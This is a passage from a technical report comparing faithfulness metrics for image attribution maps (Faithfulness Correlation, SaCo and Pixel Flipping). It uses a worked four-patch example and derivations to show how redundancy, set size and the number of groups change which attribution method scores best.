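The ceiling and the map that reaches it both depend on $n$. Maximising the correlation amounts to fitting the score drops by least squares, using a sum of attributions plus a constant. Take two patches $p$ and $r$. Moving some attribution from $r$ to $p$ changes the fit only for sets that contain exactly one of them. At the best fit such a move brings no further gain, which gives

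$$a^*_p-a^*_r=\operatorname*{average}_{T}\left[\Delta(T\cup\{p\})-\Delta(T\cup\{r\})\right],$$

where $T$ runs over all sets of $n-1$ patches chosen from the other $d-2$. In words, the difference between two attributions should equal the average change in the drop when one patch takes the other's place.

Now suppose that $p$ has a redundant partner $q$, and that losing both costs an extra $c$. Exchanging $r$ for $p$ adds this $c$ only if $q$ is already in $T$. Since $T$ takes $n-1$ of $d-2$ patches at random, that happens in a fraction $(n-1)/(d-2)$ of cases. The best-scoring map therefore gives each member of the pair its own single-patch drop plus

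$$c\,\frac{n-1}{d-2}.$$

At $n=1$ the extra credit is zero and the best map is the list of single-patch drops, which is map B. At $n=d/2$ it is $c/2$, which gives the Shapley values, map A. At $n=d-1$ each partner gets the whole of $c$. In the example:

| Set size | Map A | Map B | Map C | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 0.14 | 1.00 | −0.37 | 1.00 |
| n = 2 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
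| n = 3 | 0.84 | −0.41 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

Map B's score goes from perfect to negative when only the number of patches removed at a time changes, with the map, model and image staying the same. A developer who picks $n=1$ will conclude that occlusion is the most faithful method, and one who picks $n=2$ or $n=3$ will prefer Shapley values, even though both have calculated the scores correctly.

Computed over all sets of size $n$, a map's score is the ceiling multiplied by the correlation between its attributions and those of the best map for that $n$. For map C at $n=2$, this is 0.65 × 0.41 = 0.27. On a single image, the ceiling multiplies every map's score by the same factor, so it can't change the ranking. When a benchmark averages scores over images, the images with high ceilings influence the result more.

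Experiments on trained networks fit this account. *Towards better understanding* varied $n$ from one feature to about 80% of the input, averaging over a thousand samples per dataset. Occluding single features gave a perfect correlation at $n=1$ by construction, but the correlation fell steadily as $n$ grew in every experiment. The paper recommends Integrated Gradients and similar methods for capturing the joint effects of many features. For a shallow text classifier that behaved almost linearly, all methods tied and the correlation stayed at its maximum for nearly every $n$.

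With the defaults in Quantus, an image of 224 by 224 pixels has $n=224$ and $d=50{,}176$. By the formula, the best map then assigns each of two redundant pixels only 0.4% of their joint effect, so the metric is very nearly a test of single-pixel occlusion. With 16 of 81 grid cells, roughly the default in DEEL's version, the share is 19%.

The match with Shapley values at $n=d/2$ holds only for redundant pairs. If three patches carry the same evidence and the extra drop occurs only when all three are removed, the best map for subsets of half the 196 patches gives each of the three about a quarter of that drop, while the Shapley value gives each a third. Shapley values require mixing subset sizes in the right proportions, and *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) describes them as the best additive fit under one particular weighting of the subsets. Faigle and Grabisch recount in *Least Square Approximations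 and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) that weighting all subsets equally gives the Banzhaf value instead. That value would give each of the three patches exactly a quarter.

Shanklin and colleagues apply the same idea to lists of reasons for refusing credit. They draw sets of all sizes with the Shapley weighting and correlate the score drops with the share of listed reasons in each set. The correlation ranks lists of equal length in the same order as the average Shapley value of their reasons. Faithfulness Correlation can therefore be adapted to target Shapley values, but only by dropping its fixed set size.

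### Noise and weak signals

With $k$ random draws, the estimated correlation has a standard error of roughly $(1-\rho^2)/\sqrt{k-1}$, where $\rho$ is the true value. For 100 draws, that is about 0.10 if the true correlation is 0 and 0.06 if it is 0.65, so a gap of 0.05 between two maps of one image is little evidence of a real difference. Averaging over many images reduces the error, and using the same random sets for every map cancels some of it when the maps are compared.

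A larger problem on photographs is that random sets of pixels are all similar. If an object covers 20% of the image, a random set of 224 pixels will contain about 45 object pixels, and usually between 39 and 51. The summed attributions therefore hardly differ between sets. The effects on the model's output hardly differ either, because each set adds a similar light scattering of black dots to the image. Removing a single pixel also destroys little information if its neighbours stay in place. The remaining variation in the output drops may come mostly from pixel interactions that no map can express.

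Making $n$ larger increases the effect of each removal, but every set still contains nearly the same mix of pixels. Removing larger units works better because the mix varies more between sets. If the object fills 16 of 81 grid cells, a random set of 16 cells contains about three object cells on average, but often only one or as many as five.

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, propose a variant that removes segments of the image instead of pixels, and they report a better signal-to-noise ratio on large images. They explain this by saying that 100 draws represent the possible sets exponentially worse as images grow. That seems not quite right, because the standard error depends on the number of draws and hardly at all on how many sets exist. Using segments is still sound, because the sets differ more when the units are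 larger. However, it changes what the metric tests, because a map can then misplace attribution within a segment without lowering its score.

One Quantus example uses Faithfulness Correlation to score Integrated Gradients maps of ImageNet photographs for the classifier ResNet-18. It uses 100 draws of 224 pixels and a black fill, the same values as the current defaults. The 20 printed scores run from −0.22 to 0.22, with a mean of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.10, as one would expect if the true correlation were zero for every image. The scores therefore don't show whether the maps are faithful, and maps of random numbers would probably have produced similar ones.

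### What a correlation can't detect

Every set has $n$ members, so adding a constant $b$ to each attribution adds $nb$ to every sum and leaves the correlation unchanged. Subtracting 0.20 from every attribution in map A changes patch 4's from 0.10 to −0.10, but the map would still score 0.65. A reader would take patch 4 as evidence against the class, although removing it always lowers the output. Multiplying all attributions by a positive number doesn't change the correlation either. The metric therefore can't test whether zero is in the right place or whether the attributions add up to the model's output.

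Infidelity, a related metric, is the average squared difference between sums and drops. Unlike correlation, it is sensitive to an added constant. Over the six pairs in the example, maps A and B tie at 0.042, even though one has a correlation of 0.65 and the other 0.09. They tie because A is off by 0.25 on four pairs and B by 0.50 on one.

Faithfulness Correlation is undefined for a map that gives every pixel the same score, because the summed attributions never vary. Shanklin and colleagues note that both the sums and the output changes need some variance for the metric to be defined. The metric therefore can't assess the claim that all parts matter equally, even when that claim is true.

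The metric also assumes a linear relationship between summed attributions and output drops, so the choice of output matters. Suppose the logit of the explained class is 6 above that of its only rival, and removals lower this lead by exactly the summed attribution. Removing a set worth 2 lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.982, while removing a set worth 4 lowers it to 0.881, a drop about seven times as large. A map that correlates perfectly with logit drops would therefore score lower if the metric used probabilities. Bhatt and colleagues worked with logits, and Quantus does so by default.

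Some users replace Pearson's correlation with Spearman's, which compares ranks and so doesn't require the relation to be linear. It can't correct for redundant patches. In the example, Spearman's correlation is 0.54 for map A, 0.37 for C and 0.14 for B, which is the same order as before.

### How much the settings change the ranking

Quantus' *Tutorial Metric Parameterisation Analysis* tests these choices on 200 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and a simple network with 61% accuracy. It compares four attribution methods under 12 settings, which combine two fills (the mean colour and uniform noise), three set sizes (2, 52 and 102 pixels) and the two kinds of correlation. GradientSHAP, which averages gradients along paths from reference images, is closely related to Integrated Gradients.

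| Method | Highest score | Second | Third | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Plain gradient | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Occlusion ranked first, second, third and fourth in three of the 12 settings each, so someone could make it look best or worst by choosing one of three settings. The tutorial's chart is easy to misread because the code ranks scores from lowest to highest, but the legend labels rank 1 as "1st". The plain gradient therefore appears to rank first most often, when it actually came last in 8 of the 12 settings.

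Some of the instability comes from sampling noise rather than the settings. The tutorial used only 10 draws per image, which gives a standard error of about 0.33 for one image and 0.024 for the average of 200 images. With the mean-colour fill, sets of 2 pixels and Pearson's correlation, Integrated Gradients scored 0.081 and occlusion 0.079, a difference far smaller than the standard error. Each score also came from fresh random sets. The tutorial didn't repeat any setting several times, so it doesn't show how often the ranking changes by chance alone.

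An earlier version from Quantus used more draws, between 100 and 500, and covered 180 settings with five fills and sets of 2 to 142 pixels. Its averages still lie between 0.019 and 0.044, out of a maximum of 1. More draws make these averages more precise, but they don't show whether the maps are poor, the highest achievable score is low, or scattered pixels are the wrong thing to remove.

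## SaCo: removing groups of pixels one at a time

Faithfulness Correlation uses random sets of pixels, which have similar summed attributions in a photograph. SaCo (Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient) instead ranks the pixels by attribution, divides the ranking into equal groups, and removes each group separately from the intact image, so the groups differ in attribution as much as the map allows.

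Wu and colleagues designed SaCo in response to Pixel Flipping, which they criticize mainly for removing pixels cumulatively. In their photograph of an elephant, the top-ranked tenth of the pixels covers the animal's body and the bottom tenth covers sky. Pixel Flipping removes that sky only after the other 90% of the image is gone, so it can't compare the sky's effect with the body's. Wu and colleagues also object that Pixel Flipping ignores how far apart the two regions' attribution scores are.

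Removing pixels cumulatively can give even a random map a high score. Wu and colleagues removed the pixels of a photograph of a linnet, a small bird, a tenth at a time, following three maps, one of which consisted of random numbers. With every map, the probability of "linnet" had fallen by more than 0.9 after 30% of the pixels were gone, and it stayed low for the rest of the run, so all three maps got a high AOPC. They suspect that the model was reacting to badly damaged images. Removing a single tenth leaves 90% of the photograph in place, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

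Wu and colleagues expect a faithful map to rank the groups of pixels correctly and to reflect how much they differ in importance. SaCo tests the ranking directly but barely tests the size of the differences.

### The algorithm

1. Sort the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest and cut the ranking into $K$ groups of equal size, $G_1, \ldots, G_K$. The main experiments use $K=10$.
2. Add up the attributions in each group to get $s_1 \geq s_2 \geq \ldots \geq s_K$.
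3. Replace one group with the image's mean value and record the drop $\Delta_i$ in the probability of the predicted class. Restore the group before removing the next one.
4. Compare every pair of groups $i<j$. If $\Delta_i \geq \Delta_j$, the pair is in the right order, so add $s_i - s_j$ to the score. Otherwise subtract it.
5. Divide the result by the sum of all the differences.

As a formula,

$$F=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\sigma_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)}{\sum_{i<j}(s_i-s_j)},\qquad \sigma_{ij}=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if }\Delta_i\geq\Delta_j\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

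The score is 1 if every pair is in the right order, −1 if every pair is in the wrong order, and 0 if the correctly and wrongly ordered pairs have equal total weight. Wu and colleagues took the idea from Kendall's rank correlation, which counts pairs in the same way but weights them all equally. With $K=10$, SaCo needs only 11 runs of the model per image. The groups can also consist of whole patches, as in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers* (Sula, 2026).

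With $K=4$, each patch in the four-patch image is its own group. The drops are 0.06, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.10, and each pair contributes as follows.

| Pair | Patch with the larger drop | Map A | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.95 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | −0.01 | +0.24 | −0.96 |
| 1 and 4 | 4 | −0.21 | +0.04 | −0.97 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | +0.01 | +0.26 | −0.01 |
| 2 and 4 | 4 | −0.19 | +0.06 | −0.02 |
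| 3 and 4 | 3 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.01 |
| Sum | | −0.18 | 0.82 | −1.00 |
| Sum of differences | | 0.64 | 0.82 | 2.92 |
| **SaCo** | | **−0.28** | **1.00** | **−0.34** |

Map B, the occlusion map, gets a perfect score. Map A, which contains the Shapley values, gets a negative score, mostly because of two pairs that involve patch 4. Map A gives patches 1 and 2 about three times as much attribution as patch 4, but removing either of them alone lowers the output less than removing patch 4 does.

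### SaCo is a Gini correlation

The pairwise sum has a simpler form if no two drops are equal. Let $r_i$ be the rank of group $i$'s drop, with 1 for the smallest. The attribution $s_i$ enters the numerator with a plus sign for each of the $r_i-1$ groups with a smaller drop and with a minus sign for each of the $K-r_i$ groups with a larger one. The numerator is therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}s_i\,(2r_i-K-1)=2K\,\operatorname{cov}(s,r),$$

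because the coefficients in brackets add up to zero. The same argument works for the denominator, with the rank $q_i$ of the attribution in place of $r_i$, so

$$F=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(s,r)}{\operatorname{cov}(s,q)}.$$

For map A, the coefficients are −1, −3, 3 and 1, and the numerator is −0.31 − 0.87 + 0.90 + 0.10 = −0.18, as in the table.

Statisticians call this ratio the Gini correlation. *A Measure of Association Based on Gini's Mean Difference* (Schechtman and Yitzhaki, 1985) proposed it as a compromise between ordinary and rank correlation, since it uses the values of one variable and only the ranks of the other. *Jackknife Empirical Likelihood Methods for Gini Correlations and their Equality Testing* (Sang, Dang and Zhao, 2018) gives an estimator with the same sum over pairs as SaCo, except that a pair with equal drops adds nothing to the numerator.

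If the groups' attributions are evenly spaced, SaCo equals Spearman's rank correlation between attributions and drops. Unlike Faithfulness Correlation, SaCo doesn't change when a strictly increasing function is applied to the model's output, so it gives the same result for probabilities as for their logarithms. Switching from probabilities to logits can still change the result, because it can reorder the drops.

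The formula also shows how noisy the score is on a single image. Dividing both covariances by the same standard deviations turns $F$ into the Pearson correlation of $s$ with $r$, divided by that of $s$ with $q$. If the drops come in random order, the first correlation has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{K-1}$, and the second is at most 1. With $K=10$, an uninformative map's score on one image has a standard deviation of at least 0.33, so a score of 0.3 is weak evidence that the map is informative. An average over thousands of images can still be precise, and Wu and colleagues' average for random maps was close to zero.

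### Rescaling the map

Many attribution methods rescale their scores to run from 0 to 1 before anyone sees them, and SaCo should not depend on that step. Wu and colleagues prove that it doesn't. Multiply every pixel's attribution by a positive number $a$ and add a constant $b$. The order of the pixels stays the same, so the groups and their drops do too. In groups of $m$ pixels, each sum becomes $as_i+mb$, and the difference between two groups becomes

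$$(as_i+mb)-(as_j+mb)=a\,(s_i-s_j).$$

The factor $a$ then cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the ranking, which flips the sign of the score if there are no ties.

Wu and colleagues also considered weighting pairs by the ratio of their attributions, but rejected it because rescaling would distort the result. The distortion comes from the shift in rescaling, which can push a group's attribution close to zero and make some ratios very large. Multiplication alone would leave the ratios unchanged.

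Using differences has a cost as well. Like Faithfulness Correlation, SaCo can't tell whether a map puts zero in the right place.

However, SaCo tests negative attributions more fairly than Pixel Flipping, because it removes the most negative group from an otherwise intact image. If the map is right, the output should rise.

### What the metric found about attention maps

Wu and colleagues used SaCo to study what improves attention-based maps. They started with the attention scores of a vision transformer's last layer, then added attention from the other layers, gradients for the explained class, or both.

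| | Without gradients | With gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.1835 | 0.3783 |
| All layers | 0.2453 | 0.4558 |

Attention rollout combines attention from all layers without gradients, and TransMM does the same with gradients. Adding gradients raised the SaCo score by 106% for the last layer alone and by 86% for all layers. Combining layers helped less, raising the score by 34% without gradients and by 20% with them.

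They also treat this result as support for SaCo, because it fits the intuition that an accurate explanation needs information about the class and about the whole network. This argument is weak. If a faithfulness metric is meant to replace judgements about which maps look right, agreement with expectations about which methods should score best can't validate it.

The size of these effects also depends on the number of groups, $K$. Wu and colleagues scored ten methods with three values of $K$, averaging over three vision transformers on ImageNet. Four of the methods have not appeared earlier in this report. Transformer Attribution combines LRP with attention maps and their gradients. Partial LRP stops the backward pass at the last layer's attention, and Conservative LRP changes the rules for attention and normalisation layers. ATTCAT combines each patch's features with their gradients and the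 attention scores.

| Method | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransMM | 0.6041 | 0.4558 | 0.3651 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.5680 | 0.3902 | 0.2906 |
| Partial LRP | 0.4628 | 0.3066 | 0.2282 |
| Attention rollout | 0.3372 | 0.2453 | 0.1956 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.3200 | 0.1835 | 0.1411 |
| ATTCAT | 0.3178 | 0.3629 | 0.3617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1659 | 0.1142 | 0.1000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.1585 | 0.1647 | 0.1785 |
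| Conservative LRP | 0.0544 | 0.0155 | −0.0201 |
| LRP | 0.0246 | 0.0120 | 0.0054 |

ATTCAT scores far below Transformer Attribution with five groups ($K=5$) but clearly above it with twenty, where it almost ties with TransMM for first place. The benefit of combining layers without gradients grows from 5% at $K=5$ to 39% at $K=20$. Adding gradients to rollout has a steadier benefit, raising its score by between 79% and 87% at every $K$.

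SaCo scores at $K=5$ and $K=10$ have a correlation of 0.61. Wu and colleagues call this moderate similarity and report a higher correlation between $K=10$ and $K=20$. But 0.61 is low for two versions of one metric that share the maps, the models and the fill value. SaCo avoids Pixel Flipping's dependence on removal order, as Wu and colleagues say, but the number of groups has a comparable influence on which method scores best. They recommend choosing $K$ by weighing computing time against detail. Based on the table, anyone comparing methods should probably report scores for several values of $K$.

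### Evidence shared between groups

Removing groups one at a time prevents earlier removals from affecting later ones, but SaCo therefore never measures the effect of removing two groups together. As a result, a map that gives high attributions to two redundant groups gets a lower score.

The Shapley values do so badly in the example because, with $K=4$, patches 1 and 2 are never missing together. If each group is a single patch, and occlusion uses the same fill value and model output as SaCo, an occlusion map consists of exactly the drops that SaCo measures. It therefore scores 1 for any model whose drops are not all equal. SaCo then measures agreement with occlusion, as Faithfulness Correlation does at $n=1$.

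Larger groups can capture some of the shared evidence, and the example changes completely with two groups of two patches.

| | K = 2 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Map A | 1.00 | −0.28 |
| Map B | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Map C | 1.00 | −0.34 |

Map B puts patches 3 and 4 in its top group and the redundant pair in its bottom group. Removing the bottom group lowers the output by 0.60 and removing the top group lowers it by 0.40, so the only pair of groups is in the wrong order. With $K=2$, every score is 1 or −1. On an image of 196 patches, a group covers the area of about 39 patches at $K=5$ and about 10 at $K=20$. Redundant patches with similar attributions are more likely to share a group when the groups are large, which may partly explain why $K$ changes the ranking on real models.

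Trained networks do seem to have plenty of redundancy. *Comparing the Decision Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation* (2024) describes convolutional networks as "disjunctive", meaning they can recognise an object from any of several combinations of patches, so damaging one combination may have little effect. *ViT-CX* (2023), an attribution method for vision transformers, takes account of the same phenomenon under the name causal overdetermination.

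*Explaining RhythmFormer* (Chen and Nordling, 2026) applies SaCo to a transformer that estimates a person's pulse from a video of the face. The model outputs a waveform instead of a class, so Chen and Nordling replaced the score drop with the average absolute difference between the waveforms predicted before and after a removal. They used $K=8$ and the mean attribution of each group instead of the sum, which makes no difference when the groups are equal in size. Four attention-based methods had median scores between 0.84 and 0.92 on 141 clips, but the scores had almost no correlation with the error in the estimated heart rate. One of their explanations, which they didn't test, is that an accurate prediction can get a low SaCo if it draws on many regions and none dominates, as would happen with redundancy.

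### How the sizes of the attributions affect the score

For a given ranking, the sizes of the attributions decide how much each mistake costs. Let $g_k=s_k-s_{k+1}$ be the gap between neighbouring groups. The difference between any two groups is the sum of the gaps between them, so SaCo can be rearranged as

$$F=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}k(K-k)\,g_k\,c_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}k(K-k)\,g_k}.$$

Here $c_k$ compares each of the top $k$ groups with each of the others. It is the share of these pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. SaCo is thus a weighted average of these $K-1$ scores, which depend only on the ranking and the drops. The gaps between attributions determine the weights.

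Map A ranks the patches 1, 3, 2, 4, which gives $c_1=-1/3$, $c_2=1/2$ and $c_3=-1/3$. Its only large gap is between patches 2 and 4, so $c_3$ gets 89% of the weight. A second map has the same order but attributions of 0.41 for patch 1, 0.40 for patch 3, 0.10 for patch 2 and 0.09 for patch 4. Its large gap is in the middle, which raises the score from −0.28 to 0.46. Pixel Flipping gives both maps the same area.

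One defence of this behaviour is that a metric that accounts for the sizes of attributions should distinguish between the two maps, since one puts three patches nearly level and the other separates the top two from the bottom two. But SaCo uses the gaps between attributions only to weight the pairs, and doesn't check whether the drops differ by corresponding amounts. A map with 0.97 for patch 3, 0.02 for patch 4, 0.01 for patch 1 and 0 for patch 2 scores a perfect 1.00 because its order is right, even though patch 3's attribution is about 48 times patch 4's and its drop is only three times as large.

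Stretching a map can therefore raise its score without making it more accurate. Raising positive attributions to a high power makes the top group's attribution much larger than the others', and the score approaches $c_1$. If that group has the largest drop, the score approaches 1, even when the other nine groups are in the wrong order. This may have happened in *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* (2026), where increasing the strength of a multiplier on each patch raised SaCo from 0.340 to 0.426 while the Pixel Flipping score worsened from 8.149 to 8.515. The multiplier also changes the order of the patches, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of stretching. The attention ablation has the same weakness, since weighting by gradients changes both how concentrated a map is and how it ranks the patches.

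Even without deliberate stretching, pairs that include a few extreme groups account for much of the weight. With ten evenly spaced groups, the 17 pairs that include the top or bottom group make up 38% of all pairs but 49% of the weight. Real maps are often much more uneven. If each group has half the attribution of the one above it, pairs with the top group account for 57% of the weight, and pairs with either of the top two account for 82%. In map C, pairs with the top patch account for 99%. An unusual drop from removing the top group can then determine the result.

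Small parts of the input can change the score a lot. Chen and Nordling examined a clip in which a person rubbed one eye for 6 of 160 frames. Beyond Intuition, the method with the highest median, scored −0.53 on it. When they replaced those six frames with neighbouring ones, its score rose to 0.76, and the other three methods' scores rose too. They interpret the shared rise as a sign that SaCo behaves consistently across methods. But the new frames changed both the maps and the drops, so we can't tell from this experiment which caused the low score.

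### Ranks and ties

SaCo uses only the ranks of the drops, so a difference of 0.0001 between two drops counts as much as a difference of 0.5. If patch 4's drop in the example were 0.03 instead of 0.10 and map A stayed the same, the two heavily penalized pairs would be in the right order and the score would rise from −0.28 to 0.97. If several groups in a photograph have almost no effect, noise may determine their order, but SaCo still adds or subtracts the full difference in attribution.

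A second version of the Gini correlation ranks the attributions and uses the actual sizes of the drops. It gives 0.17 for map A, 1.00 for B and −0.46 for C. Map A's score becomes positive because its mistakes about patch 4 involve drops that differ by only 0.04 and 0.06. But this version ignores the sizes of the attributions, which was one of Wu and colleagues' complaints about Pixel Flipping.

Wu and colleagues state the condition as a strict inequality in their text, but their algorithm counts equal drops as a success. If a model gives the same output for every input, every drop is zero and every pair of groups ties. SaCo then gives a score of 1 to any map whose groups differ in attribution, including one made of random numbers.

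Exact ties are probably rare in practice, but they can occur when a model is so confident that the computer rounds its probability to 1. Suppose that only one of ten groups has any effect and the map ranks it last, with evenly spaced attributions. The nine pairs that include this group are in the wrong order and the other 36 are ties, so the score is 0.45. If ties added nothing to the numerator, as in the usual Gini correlation, the score would be −0.27.

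## Why the three formulas can pick different winners

For the four-patch image, each metric gives its best score (in bold) to a different map. Here, Faithfulness Correlation removes two patches at a time, and SaCo uses four groups of one patch each.

| | Pixel Flipping area (lower is better) | Faithfulness Correlation, n = 2 | SaCo, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map A (Shapley values) | 0.545 | **0.65** | −0.28 |
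| Map B (occlusion) | 0.585 | 0.09 | **1.00** |
| Map C (invented numbers) | **0.485** | 0.27 | −0.34 |

All nine scores come from the same model and fill value, and none involves random sampling. Measurement noise therefore can't explain why map B comes last on two metrics and gets a perfect score on the third.

### Removing redundant patches together or separately

Most of the disagreement comes from the redundant patches, 1 and 2. SaCo never removes both at once, Faithfulness Correlation removes both in one of its six pairs, and Pixel Flipping eventually removes both in every run, with the map determining how early.

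The effect is easy to measure by keeping the three maps fixed and varying the extra drop that occurs when both patches are missing, which is 0.50 in the example.

| Extra drop | Pixel Flipping | Faithfulness Correlation | SaCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.27 | B | B | B |
| 0.27 to 0.30 | B | A | B |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | C | A | B |

With no extra drop, the metrics all rank the maps B, A, C. As the extra drop grows, map B loses on Pixel Flipping because its run removes the second redundant patch last. The SaCo scores stay the same because the extra drop doesn't affect any of the four images that SaCo tests.

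When two patches are redundant, SaCo therefore favours occlusion maps, Pixel Flipping favours maps that rank both patches near the top, and Faithfulness Correlation with pairs favours maps that split the credit between them. SaCo misleads a reader who wants to know what evidence the model uses, since it rewards map B for placing the most damaging pair at the bottom. The other two metrics mislead a reader who wants to know what would happen if one patch changed, because map B shows exactly that and they favour other maps over it.

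Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, found that the number of altered inputs can also change the winner on real data. They explained a spam classifier using Integrated Gradients with several reference points, and measured how much the output changed when they altered the top $k$ inputs. Emails of the opposite class were the best reference up to $k=11$, a sample of the training data was best from 12 to 41, and the median input was best after that. Redundancy is one possible reason. Another is that a map can rank its first ten inputs well and the next thirty badly.

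*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) conjectures that when a model multiplies its inputs, the smallest total error any attribution can achieve over all subsets of the inputs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This suggests that no attribution of a large input can pass every deletion test. The average error need not be large, however, because the number of subsets also grows exponentially. In the paper's fitted curve for a related insertion test, each added input increases the growing part of the total by about 22%, while the number of subsets doubles.

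### Order and magnitude

Pixel Flipping ranks C above A and Faithfulness Correlation ranks A above C because only Faithfulness Correlation uses the sizes of the attributions. Map C puts the patches in a good order but gives them poor sizes. The three pairs that include patch 1 have nearly equal attribution sums, but removing them causes very different drops. Redundancy alone doesn't explain the disagreement, since both metrics remove patches 1 and 2 together at some point.

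Giving map C more reasonable attribution sizes almost removes this disagreement. With attributions of 0.31, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.10 for patches 1 to 4, its patch order and its area of 0.485 stay the same, but its Faithfulness Correlation rises from 0.27 to 0.646, close to map A's 0.648. Pixel Flipping overrates the original map C if anyone will use its attribution values, while Faithfulness Correlation underrates it if only the ranking matters.

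SaCo would rank map B first even if every pair of patches counted equally, regardless of magnitude. B would still score 1.00, while A would score 0 and C would score −0.33.

### Who chooses the removed sets

Pixel Flipping also tests different maps on different images, because each map's ranking determines which patches are removed. The runs for maps A and C differ only in the image after two steps. By then, A's run has removed patches 1 and 3, leaving an output of 0.64, and C's has removed patches 1 and 2, leaving 0.40. This difference accounts for the entire 0.06 gap between their areas. If the extra drop were 0.26 instead of 0.50, the two outputs would be equal and the maps would tie.

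Faithfulness Correlation can test every map on the same sets of patches, including sets that Pixel Flipping never tests. If removing patches 2 and 4 together lowered the output by 0.44 instead of 0.14, map A's correlation would fall from 0.65 to 0.35. The Pixel Flipping areas would stay the same, because none of the three runs includes the image with only those two patches removed.

On a larger image, however, random sets rarely include both patches of a particular redundant pair. With 196 patches, a random pair has a 1 in 19,110 chance of being that pair, and a random set of 20 patches contains both only about 1% of the time. If a map ranks the two patches at the top, Pixel Flipping flips both in its first two steps. A map can therefore score well on Pixel Flipping for finding a rare but important combination that Faithfulness Correlation will mostly miss.

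SaCo's groups normally depend on the map too. With one patch per group, as in the example, every map gets the same tests.

### Probabilities near 0 and 1

The choice between logits and probabilities can add to the disagreement, because a change in the logits hardly affects a probability that is close to 0 or 1. If the logit of the explained class is 6 above that of its only rival, and two patches contribute 4 each to this lead, removing either patch lowers the probability by 0.12, but removing both lowers it by 0.88. The patches look redundant when measured by probability, although their contributions to the lead in logits are additive.

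Unlike real redundancy, this effect can't make Pixel Flipping and SaCo disagree about the correct order. If the contributions add up in the logit and there is only one rival class, removing a patch with a larger contribution always lowers the probability more, whichever other patches have been removed. A map with the right order therefore gets the best possible Pixel Flipping area and a SaCo score of 1, with either logits or probabilities. Faithfulness Correlation can disagree with them when computed on probabilities because it requires a linear relationship, but switching to logits restores agreement.

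Real classifiers have many classes, and their outputs are noisy. SaCo may rank groups by tiny, meaningless differences when the probability is near 1, and Pixel Flipping can no longer distinguish between maps when the probability is near 0.

Wu and colleagues suspected damaged images in the case of the linnet photograph, but saturation may also have flattened the curves, since they plotted only probabilities. Their larger experiments include a Pixel Flipping score on a logarithmic scale, which spreads out small probabilities. Integrated Gradients came first on both that score and AOPC, so the flattening near 0 probably didn't decide the winner in those experiments.

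### A common framework

Shanklin and colleagues give a formal definition of this kind of disagreement. Two metrics $F$ and $F'$ are rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model score and input, there are two explanations $e$ and $e'$ such that

$$e \succ_F e' \quad\text{and}\quad e' \succ_{F'} e,$$

where $e \succ_F e'$ means that $F$ scores $e$ as more faithful. The four-patch image shows that all three metrics are rank-non-equivalent to one another. Pixel Flipping and Faithfulness Correlation reverse A and C, Faithfulness Correlation and SaCo reverse A and B, and Pixel Flipping and SaCo reverse B and C.

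Two metrics are rank-non-equivalent if they disagree on a single example, so the definition doesn't tell us how often metrics disagree in practice. Even two versions of Faithfulness Correlation meet it, because the version with single patches and the version with pairs rank A and B in opposite orders.

Shanklin and colleagues give a proof with four inputs and three attribution maps, in which infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency each rank a different map first. Their example also relies on redundancy, since removing one input lowers the score by 2 and removing another lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19.

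They then write each metric in a common form,

$$\mathrm{Faith}_\Sigma(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu_{x,e}}\left[\ell_{x,e}(\omega;s)\right].$$

The comparison distribution $\nu_{x,e}$ determines which altered inputs to test. The assessment $\ell_{x,e}$ is what the metric records for each altered input $\omega$, based on the model's score $s$. The aggregation $\mathcal{A}$ turns these records into one number. A faithfulness specification $\Sigma$ is a particular choice of all three.

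Their eight reconstructed metrics include Faithfulness Correlation and AOPC but not SaCo, so the last row below is not theirs.

| Metric | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | Random sets of $n$ patches | Score drop and summed attribution | Pearson correlation |
| AOPC | The map's top $k$ patches, for each $k$ from 0 to $L$ | Score drop | Mean |
| SaCo | One of the map's $K$ groups, each equally likely | Score drop and summed attribution | Weighted share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order |

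Faithfulness Correlation uses the map only to calculate the score, not to choose which pixels to perturb, so it can use the same perturbed images for every map. AOPC uses the map only to decide the order in which pixels are perturbed, so the sizes of the attributions don't affect the score beyond setting that order. SaCo uses the map both to choose which pixels to perturb together and to calculate the score.

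In this framework, SaCo's check of two groups has to be part of the aggregation, because each assessment may use the model's score on only the original input and one altered input, and the check needs two altered images. The aggregation can include the check because SaCo can be calculated from the full list of drops and summed attributions without running the model again. Shanklin and colleagues accept that a metric may have more than one valid decomposition.

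The metrics can be grouped by what they require of an explanation. Faithfulness Correlation requires attributions to track changes in the model's score, and SaCo would fit in the same group. AOPC requires the score to fall when the top features are removed, while Insertion requires the top features to support a high score by themselves. AOPC and Insertion both use only the map's order, but they test different claims, which helps explain why reversing the removal order can change the winner.

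### Different claims, or errors in measuring the same one?

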